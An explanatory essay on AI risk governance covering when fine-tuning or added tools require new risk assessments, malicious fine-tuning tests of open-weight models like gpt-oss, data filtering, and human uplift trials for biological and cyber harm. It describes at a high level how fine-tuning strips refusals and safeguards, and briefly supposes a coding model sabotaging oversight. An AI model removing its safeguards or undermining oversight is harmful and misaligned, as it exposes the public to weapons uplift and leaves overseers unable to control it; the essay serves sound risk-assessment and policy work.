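The same amount of compute or money can have very different effects depending on the method. Low-rank adaptation needs less compute than full fine-tuning, for example, so it can achieve more with a given budget. The modifier's aim also matters, since adding a skill is much harder than removing one. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose experiments to find out which proxies, such as compute or money, predict changes in a model's capabilities. For one fine-tuning method, researchers would vary the proxies systematically, apply each setting to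 several models and measure how the capability profiles change. If a proxy predicts the changes well enough, the regulator can set a threshold for it. They suggest starting with a few popular methods, including low-rank adaptation, distillation and quantisation, which stores the weights with less numerical precision.

Such experiments would be very useful, but they would need to test methods together as well as one at a time. With any one of its three kinds of training alone, the bug-finder solved fewer than 10 exercises, so a threshold based on those results might have classed all three as minor changes.

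A mathematical bound on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour would provide stronger assurance. A developer could then assess the worst case once and allow any modification within the limit. This would fit well with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, under which a change that the provider planned for in the initial assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification.

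Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that provides such a bound, and doubt that anyone will develop one soon. In general, no one can guarantee how a deep learning model will adapt to new data before seeing the data. Forecasts can still be right most of the time, as the *Alignment Forecasting* results suggest, but a developer can't use them to rule out a dangerous change.

### The code of practice and material changes

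For developers of models with systemic risk, the EU's voluntary code of practice has a more detailed set of triggers. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer has to update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The listed examples include:

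- a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or "affordances" (what it can act on), for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computing power when it runs
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- new evidence that the earlier tests were inaccurate

A change to a model can require a new risk assessment no matter how little compute it uses. A few thousand training examples can be enough, and so can connecting the model to a debugger, which doesn't change the weights. If the developer deliberately changes a model that it offers in the EU, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before making the changed version available. It doesn't have to repeat parts of the old assessment that still apply.

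A near miss involving a similar model is also a sensible reason to reassess risk. If one developer discovers that its coding model has started to sabotage oversight, competitors that use the same training methods have reason to check their own models, even if they haven't changed the weights for months.

The word "materially" is the weak point, because a developer has to test a model to find out whether a change is material, yet the duty to do the full assessment starts only once there are grounds to think it is. Under the code, the developer deals with this by running lighter evaluations at trigger points it chooses and justifies in advance. These points can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, number of users or access to tools, and the tests can be automated. If the results look worrying, the developer has to assess the model more thoroughly.

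Developers must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip it if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed.

This last exception matters for fine-tuned versions because it also excuses a developer from independent testing and from publishing a summary of its report. To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way for harm to arise, the model's benchmark scores must be comparable, and the safety margin must be wide enough to allow for uncertainty. The developer must also know of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially. A team that had just trained a model to use a debugger would find it hard to claim that it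 knew of no such difference.

If each of five updates raises a model's score by 2 points, every step may look minor while the total gain is 10 points. The code limits this by restricting which models can serve as the reference. Normally the reference model must have had a full assessment, and the developer must have found its risks acceptable. A model already on the market when the code appeared in July 2025 is exempt from this requirement unless there is another good reason to think its risks unacceptable. If a model can no longer serve as the reference, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

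### "Substantially modified" in state law

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. For developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the report must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires these larger developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report.

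Leaving the definition to developers has some advantages. They know their models better than the legislature does, and a fixed number in a statute would soon be out of date. But a developer with a vague definition can more easily call an update minor, and outsiders will find it hard to prove otherwise.

Fine-tuning also affects which models the law covers. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer that uses 9×10²⁵ operations on the original run and 2×10²⁵ on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, although neither run alone exceeds the threshold.

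How the law applies to modifications by third parties is open to dispute. Suppose a small company fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 2×10²⁶ operations to train, and sells access to the result. The company probably doesn't have to publish a report, because the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of computing power to train the model, and the company has used a tiny fraction of that amount. The original developer did use that much, but it hasn't deployed the modified version. On this reading, nobody has to publish a report about the version people are using. One could also argue that the company does have to publish one, because it has deployed a substantially modified frontier model.

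This outcome is defensible because the original developer can't test every variant that strangers make, and a small company might be unable to afford the assessment expected of a frontier laboratory. But it leaves the original release as the main time to consider what others will do with the weights.

New York's RAISE Act, after amendments, follows the California law closely. It doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

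### Developers' own triggers

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the published framework that SB 53 requires, but the document does not define a substantially modified model. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risk and update its report if, for example, further post-training materially changes a model's capabilities, a new use or integration in OpenAI's systems materially increases the risk, or a serious incident occurs. It may also run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that the model's risk profile has changed.

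OpenAI's wording for the six-month check is looser than the code's. Under the code, a developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's *capabilities* haven't *materially* changed. On a literal reading, OpenAI could skip the update for a model that had become more deceptive or gained access to new tools, if it was no more capable than before. Another trigger might still catch the problem, but the six-month check is meant to catch cases that the others miss.

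OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is broader in some respects. It covers incremental updates and distilled models if their capabilities increase by an unexpectedly large amount. It also covers significant changes to how OpenAI offers a model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or publishing its weights, if the changes mean that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Because the criterion for updates and distilled models depends on what was expected, developers have another reason to write down forecasts before training. Without a written forecast, a team can decide afterward that almost any result was expected.

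Other developers have chosen different triggers. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies heavily on risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months. A regular schedule is good at catching gradual changes that no single update would reveal, but a powerful new combination could be in use for months before the next report unless something else prompts an earlier assessment. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to the EU code, because it calls for a further assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

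Earlier policies relied more on fixed multiples of compute. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic's 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar work, while Google DeepMind initially aimed for a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress. Multiples of that size make sense for planning large training runs, but fine-tuning can improve a model with far less added compute, which is why the Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies also included time limits.

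### A trigger for a small company

The bug-finding company has no legal duty to adopt any of these triggers, but it could choose a simple one, such as running the same 25 representative exercises after every change to the model or its tools. If the model solved 4 or more, the company would pause the release and repeat the full assessment.

The original model solves 4% of exercises, so it would set off this alarm by chance about 2% of the time. A version with one kind of training solves 9% and would set it off about 18% of the time. The full combination solves 41% and would go undetected in about 1 test out of 500. The test would therefore cost little to run and rarely interrupt harmless work, but would almost certainly catch the jump to 41%. The company would still need some unrelated questions to catch emergent misalignment.

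After the combination has passed a full assessment, 4 out of 25 is no longer a useful alarm, because the model will nearly always exceed it. The company could then require a new assessment whenever the score on the full set of exercises rises by 10 percentage points over an earlier version's. Suppose the model improves by 3 points a month. If the company always compares it with the previous month's version, the alarm will probably never go off, even though after a year the model will solve 77% of the exercises instead of 41%. If the company compares it with the last version that had a full assessment, the improvement will reach 12 points in the fourth month, which will trigger a new assessment.

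## How do developers test what fine-tuning could add?

Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer has to estimate the risk from what other people could turn it into. It can't wait to reassess the risk after each change, because other people will make the changes on their own computers. Testing only the version it plans to release will usually underestimate the risk.

Fine-tuning made a large difference to the test results of gpt-oss, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. On a test of long written questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored about 0% because it refused to answer, a behavior that anyone with the weights could change. OpenAI also trained a version that no longer refused and was better at biology, and that version beat the expert baseline of about 20%.

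Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Some developers have tried to build safeguards that survive such fine-tuning, but even the best last for only several hundred training steps (small adjustments of the weights) when outside teams attack them. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), standard tests can therefore give only a lower bound on the worst case, and developers should treat worst-case fine-tuning tests as necessary before an open release.

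Fine-tuning can also add dangerous skills as a by-product of harmless work, as it did for the bug-finding company.

### Whose worst case?

An attacker with unlimited money and skill could train a dangerous model from scratch and wouldn't need anybody else's weights. A worst-case estimate is therefore only meaningful if it states what the attacker has to work with:

worst case = highest score of any version that an attacker with the stated skill, data, compute and tools could make

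OpenAI's way of estimating this is malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which the developer itself fine-tunes the model towards harmful capability before release to see how far it gets. The method comes from Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of gpt-oss that later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They assumed a capable attacker:

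| What to specify | Assumption in the gpt-oss study |
|---|---|
| Skill | Knows machine learning well and has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning |
| Data | Can collect specialised data on harmful skills |
| Compute | Can spend millions of dollars on computing time, but can't train a comparable model from scratch |
| Tools | A web browser for biology, and a browser and command line for cybersecurity |

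Each assumption can change the estimate. The bug-finding company would get a much lower estimate if it assumed the attacker was a teenager with one graphics card than if it assumed a criminal group that employs engineers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes a systematic way to profile likely attackers before an open release.

Even for a single assumed attacker, a developer can't try every version of the model that the attacker could make. An MFT score is therefore also a lower bound on what the attacker could achieve, though usually a much better one than the released model's score. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning is only one way to tamper with a model. An attacker could also merge it with other models, distil it or delete some of its weights. Researchers don't yet know which of these attacks a developer has to test and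 which are redundant, and there is no standard procedure.

### The gpt-oss results

Shortly before the release of the two gpt-oss models, Wallace and colleagues worked on the larger one, which has about 120 billion parameters. They made one version that no longer refused, then tried to maximise its ability in biology and in cybersecurity. They did not try this for AI self-improvement, because they considered the model far from OpenAI's High level there and thought a little extra training would hardly help.

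For comparison, they used OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below High, and three leading open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

| Biology test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Result for gpt-oss after MFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point above o3 and about level with Kimi K2 |
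| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 and within noise of the three open-weight models |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed, using 52 protocols that are not online | The 80th percentile of 12 specialists | Below o3, but significantly above the open-weight models |

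SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison. That lead over DeepSeek is small for tests of this size. One had 101 questions, so a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 5 points, and another had only 70. Averaging over four tests reduces the error, but the result doesn't show that gpt-oss is far ahead.

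In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved very little. The researchers used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The score on the professional-level exercises rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance, and the score remained below o3's. They also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes several linked steps. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

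Wallace and colleagues then tried other ways to bring out more ability, such as supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

Attackers can also simply try again. The researchers described the benefit of this with the formula

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

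where p is the success rate of a single attempt and α allows for the model repeating its mistakes. Suppose that p is 20%. If the attempts are independent, α is 1 and 7 attempts give a better than 75% chance of success. If α is 0.3, the same chance takes about 440 attempts. For gpt-oss on the professional exercises, the fitted curve gave 367 attempts to reach 75%. That many failed break-ins would probably alert the owner of a live system. But an attacker who is looking for flaws in a downloaded copy of some open-source software can fail in private as often as they like, and this is exactly the kind of work the bug-finder does.

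OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what people could already download, without substantially advancing the frontier. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### Why biology improved and cybersecurity hardly did

OpenAI applied similar effort to biology and cybersecurity, so the difference in results can help predict the effect of a combination. Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding browsing. Neither could help much with cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%.

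How much a method adds therefore depends on what is holding the model back. Refusals are a particular problem for testing because they can hide the effects of other changes. Suppose a model refuses a set of dangerous questions and so answers 0% of them correctly, with or without a browser. Once someone removes the refusals, it answers 20% correctly without a browser and 35% with one. A developer who tested browsing only on the released model would conclude that it adds nothing, although it adds 15 percentage points once the refusals are gone. The developer could not have predicted the 35% from the effect of each change alone, whether measured in percentage points, odds or success rates. Developers should therefore test added tools and skills on a version without refusals, as Wallace and colleagues did.

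The model's failures in cybersecurity were mostly general ones. It misjudged how long its commands would take, gave up on promising approaches too early, or stopped working and guessed. Since gpt-oss already had extensive training in using tools and solving long tasks, the researchers were not surprised that some extra hacking practice made little difference. The bug-finding company started from a model that had much more to learn from a debugger, which may be why its combination helped so much. A developer shouldn't assume that methods which did little for gpt-oss will do little for a different model.

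The cybersecurity results also describe models of mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues reported that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in this area. Thirteen months later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. A model that no longer gives up early or loses track of time may benefit far more from specialised training than gpt-oss did, or it may be dangerous without any. The testing method is still useful, but the near-zero gain from 2025 is no evidence that fine-tuning would add little to the hacking ability of a 2026 model.

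### Which way do the errors point?

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools, because they lacked the capacity to do so for every model. They compared the worst case for gpt-oss with something closer to the ordinary case for its rivals. This exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, which makes the finding of a small marginal risk more convincing, but the size of the lead on equal terms remains unknown. With the same training, DeepSeek R1-0528 might have caught up or might have gained less.

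The comparison with o3 could instead understate the risk of releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from a hosted model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. A real attacker has to do this without losing their account. The fine-tuned gpt-oss can score below o3 on a test and still be more useful to a criminal, because it runs privately and never refuses. A score below o3's is therefore good evidence about gpt-oss's capability but weaker evidence about what publishing its weights would change.

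Most of the tests were also proxy evaluations, meaning harmless tests of skills that a harmful task would need. A model that finds a mistake in a protocol has some of the knowledge needed to grow a virus, but only trials with people can measure how much it would help someone grow one. Proxies are more useful for ruling a danger out. If a model can't complete an attack on a simple simulated network, it probably can't attack a hospital on its own, but a model that succeeds may still fail against real defences.

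OpenAI's attempt to find the maximum also had limits. The training data were fairly small, and the cybersecurity part contained no examples of real, previously unknown flaws. The scaffolding was basic, although earlier research had found that models do better when they can delegate parts of a task to other agents. The researchers also did not try adding back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Because of these limits, the true worst case could be higher than the reported one. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the release, so it matters that someone outside the company checked the method.

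### METR's review

That reviewer was METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of advanced AI models. OpenAI asked it to suggest further tests or ways to bring out dangerous capabilities more fully, and would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR initially worked from a draft of the study with preliminary results for a different model, o4-mini.

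METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 of them as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of the 17. METR counted 8, presumably because it lists one urgent recommendation as only partly addressed. OpenAI carried out only 2 of the 6 additional evaluations that METR proposed.

The review improved the study. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so a model's rating might depend on it. An early version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

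OpenAI partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. It replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it registered them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss scored but not what score would have stopped the release. As with forecasts, they can confirm that a developer kept to its thresholds only if someone independent holds a dated copy.

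METR also noted that the study's definition of the attacker did not cover an organisation with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, an omission that matters a great deal for combinations. One example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes its own weights for others to build on.

The bug-finder could easily improve this way. Suppose its developer tests what a gang could do with $20,000 and finds that it could raise the score from 41 exercises to 45. A security start-up with $2 million and years of private bug reports could raise it to 70. The start-up has no wish to attack anyone, but it publishes the improved model. The gang can now download that model and spend its $20,000 improving it further. A worst-case test therefore has to consider what legitimate companies are likely to publish, as well as what criminals can afford to train.

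METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study.

### Can a developer leave out the dangerous knowledge?

The results of a worst-case test would be less alarming if the model had never learned the dangerous material. Two studies from August 2025 seem to disagree about whether leaving that material out of the training data works.

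OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well in biology, so the reduction apparently had no substantial effect.

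O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got a much more encouraging result in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models knew much less about topics related to biological threats but did just as well on other subjects. This gap in knowledge largely persisted through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text on those topics, while safeguards that the researchers added after the original training failed more than ten times sooner.

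The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they tested different measures. Halving the amount of biology text is much weaker than removing every document that a filter flags, because a model can still learn a fact from the copies that remain. If part of the loss falls with the amount of data N as N^(−β), as in the scaling laws for fine-tuning, and β is 0.1, halving N raises that part by only about 7%. OpenAI also filtered out hazardous texts, but its researchers singled out the halving in the comparison with o4-mini.

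The models also differ in size. The small ones were trained only until the unfiltered version correctly answered half the questions on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would get a quarter right. A far larger model may be able to infer missing facts from related ones. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether such models need more extensive filtering.

The tests also measured different abilities. O'Brien and colleagues mostly measured what their models knew, whereas several of OpenAI's tests reward reasoning about an experiment that has gone wrong. Such reasoning may depend more on general ability than on any particular document.

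The *Deep Ignorance* experiment gives clearer evidence that filtering caused the difference, because its models were otherwise nearly identical. gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many ways that nobody outside OpenAI can see, and those differences could hide a benefit from filtering. But the gpt-oss comparison involves models that people use in practice. Casper and colleagues, whose lead researchers also led the *Deep Ignorance* work, conclude that filtering can limit technical knowledge but that its effect depends on how developers do it. They add that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed, which makes comparisons difficult.

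Filtering has less effect on an attacker who combines methods. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in their input, for instance by a search engine. Another safeguard helped against this, but none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. A developer who tested the two attacks separately could wrongly conclude that some pair of defences would stop an attacker who used both.

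Those attacks also used little training. The 300 million tokens were about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker in the gpt-oss study could spend many thousands of times as much. Similar concerns apply to models trained on DNA and protein sequences instead of text. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in such a model after filtering and that common techniques can recover it.

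### Few developers have followed

gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model for which Casper and colleagues knew of any published fine-tuning tests of this kind from before release. By their account, then, the developers of the three open-weight models that OpenAI used for comparison (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba) had published none for those models. This gives developers a poor incentive. If nobody tests for tampering, a developer can make a model look safe by training it to refuse, even if those refusals disappear within an hour of release.

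The model card for Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in 2026, explains how Meta rated the model's risk and is reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*. The card reports no tests that used malicious fine-tuning. Meta tested the model on six biology and chemistry benchmarks, where it was roughly level with others of its size and behind the larger Kimi K3 on all six. Meta inferred a cybersecurity risk of "moderate or lower" without separate tests, because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had the same rating.

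This reasoning is fairly persuasive for a small model, since an attacker could start from a stronger one. But it compares models as released, and they may not respond equally well to further training. A rating inferred from another model is also no more reliable than the original rating. If any part of the original rating depended on filters running on the developer's servers, that part would not apply to a downloadable model.

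The argument is harder to make for the model Meta released on 15 October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model of 816 billion parameters built for coding and working with tools. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same day, so anyone with enough computing power could start combining methods immediately. It is unclear whether Meta tested before the release what harmful capabilities malicious fine-tuning could add.

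Outside testers can fill some of the gap, but only after the weights are public. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind leading hosted models on biology and hacking tasks, and it refused none of the tasks. Because there were hardly any refusals to remove, these results are probably closer to the worst case than an ordinary test of gpt-oss would be, but they don't include what specialised training could add.

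A developer that can't afford a large MFT project can instead let outsiders fine-tune a hosted copy of the model while it keeps the weights and watches the results. Casper and colleagues mention this as a possible stage before open release. The developer would leave the training data largely unrestricted, since the aim is to see what people would do with the weights. The main weakness is that a patient attacker can avoid being watched by waiting for the download, but legitimate users would still reveal many of the obvious combinations. Suppose the bug-finding company gave 50 vetted customers three months to try this, and their best version solved 60 exercises. The company should then judge an open release by a score of at least 60, even though its own model solves 41.

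## How much does a model help someone cause harm?

A worst-case test gives a score for the model, but the harm also depends on what people manage to do with it and how well they would have done without it. Uplift is the increase in a person's success at a task with the model, compared with a stated alternative such as an internet search. If p₀ is the chance of success with the alternative and p₁ is the chance with the model, one can express uplift in two ways:

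difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ / p₀

Suppose the bug-finder raises a teenager's chance of breaking into a small company's server from 1 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000, and a professional criminal's chance from 40% to 60%. The teenager becomes six times as likely to succeed but gains only half a percentage point, while the professional becomes 1.5 times as likely to succeed and gains 20 points. A headline about "sixfold uplift" would be accurate for the teenager but would leave out the professional's larger gain in percentage points.

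The number of extra break-ins is the difference between the two success rates multiplied by the number of attempts. The model adds 4 break-ins if 20 professionals each try once, and 50 if 10,000 teenagers do. A developer should therefore publish both success rates, so that readers can work out the ratio and the difference. It should also estimate how many people would try.

### Why a higher score may not help anyone

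A model can improve on a benchmark without making its users more successful. Users may already be able to find the extra answers online, or the answers may not address what was holding them back. They may also not know what to ask, or may not notice when the model is wrong. For these reasons, Anthropic argues that measuring AI's contribution to biological risk requires trials with real people, and that these trials should compare AI with the most accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet.

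Many benchmarks have also become too easy. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows models approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, well above the experts' scores. If two models both score close to 100%, their scores are very weak evidence about which one would help a novice more.

A model can give good answers without producing material uplift. In a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, 527 non-experts planned fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with or without help from an unreleased model (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Specialists judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 69% of the chemical plans made with it, but the model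 did not improve the chemical plans enough to meet the study's definition of material uplift.

Users can also achieve less with a model than its benchmark performance suggests. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That is a large uplift, but the models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

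### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience used harmless materials to work on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

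The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was so small that it could have missed a doubling of the success rate. Five of the 76 people in the internet group succeeded, so at least 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant on the researchers' test. If 12 had succeeded, their rate would have been 15.6%, more than twice the internet group's 6.6%, but the difference would still not have been significant.

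Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which would have required about 75 people per group. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also predicted rates that were too high, at 12% and 27%. The researchers calculated that, with the internet group's low success rate, they'd had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Tripling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, and even an effect of that size would have gone undetected in a trial like this more than a quarter of the time.

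Other measures were more favourable to the models. In growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. A larger share of the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that a model makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

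The researchers chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The trial as a whole is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices many times more successful in the laboratory, but it can't distinguish between no help and a doubling of their success.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic's trials have measured whether a model helps people write a plan, which is much quicker to test. In July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven developers with an entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

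The system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes one such trial from 2025. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group with only the internet scored 25% on average. The group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% (an uplift of 1.70 times), and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% (an uplift of 2.53 times).

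Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, but that Opus 4 was too close to needing them to rule it out. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trial contributed to Opus 4's stricter designation.

The trouble with setting these thresholds as ratios is that the result depends so much on the internet group's score. Since that group scored 25%, even a perfect plan from everybody with a model would have been an uplift of only 4 times, so no model could have reached the upper threshold. If the internet group had scored 22%, the same score for Opus 4 would have been an uplift of nearly 2.9 times, just over the lower threshold. With groups this small, a single weak plan could make that difference, so Anthropic's cautious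 reading of the result was sensible.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reports a later planning trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these failures, and the 10 using the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Ten people in an earlier trial with Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, though they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote by itself averaged 4.0 failures.

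Anthropic had said beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and Mythos Preview did not come close to meeting that mark. Anthropic still applied real-time classifiers and access controls to keep the model from helping with known weapons, because other evidence suggested danger. For instance, the typical expert in a separate exercise thought the model would save a specialist meaningful time, which met another of Anthropic's preset marks.

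In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophe with a biological agent. The graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. This supported Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not yet give significant help in creating new kinds of weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes.

In June 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 but called it "much less clear" than for earlier models. In a September review, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers asked the company to scale up its evaluations with people and to conduct independent risk assessments.

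### Why plans can improve more than experiments

Participants in the laboratory trial could use Claude Opus 4, the same model that raised scores by a factor of 2.53 in the planning trial, so a difference in models probably doesn't explain the contrast. The two results may not conflict, since 2.53 lies within the laboratory trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. But there are several reasons to expect a real gap between planning and laboratory results.

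One difference is how the trials count success. A plan earns marks for each correct part, while an attempt to grow a virus either works or fails. In the Opus 4 trial, every participant made at least one critical failure. If Anthropic had counted only plans without such failures, every group would have scored zero and the trial would have shown no uplift.

Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to convey in writing, such as keeping cells free of contamination. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. Over the weeks, people with models lost some confidence in them, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

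How much a model helps also depends on how much time the person has. A model that finds the right instructions in an hour is a great help to someone with two days, but over eight weeks, someone using only the internet can catch up with someone using the model.

A laboratory trial can also miss an uplift that a planning trial would detect. If a model raises the chance of having a workable plan from 25% to 60%, and one in ten people with a workable plan can carry it out, the chance of overall success rises from 2.5% to 6%. Both increases are by a factor of 2.4, but with 77 people in each group, the laboratory trial would expect about two successes without the model and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

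Planning trials are therefore better for early warning, while laboratory trials are better for showing whether a model's help is still useful when people work with real equipment. Laboratory trials are also slow. Anthropic had released several newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026.

### Fewer people in cybersecurity tests

Trials with people seem rarer in cybersecurity. Anthropic tested Opus 4's hacking skills by having the model solve challenges by itself, and its policy set no formal threshold for those skills. Testing the model alone is more reasonable here than in biology, because a model with a command line can carry out much of an attack without human help. The bug-finder's 41 exercises are complete attacks on test programs.

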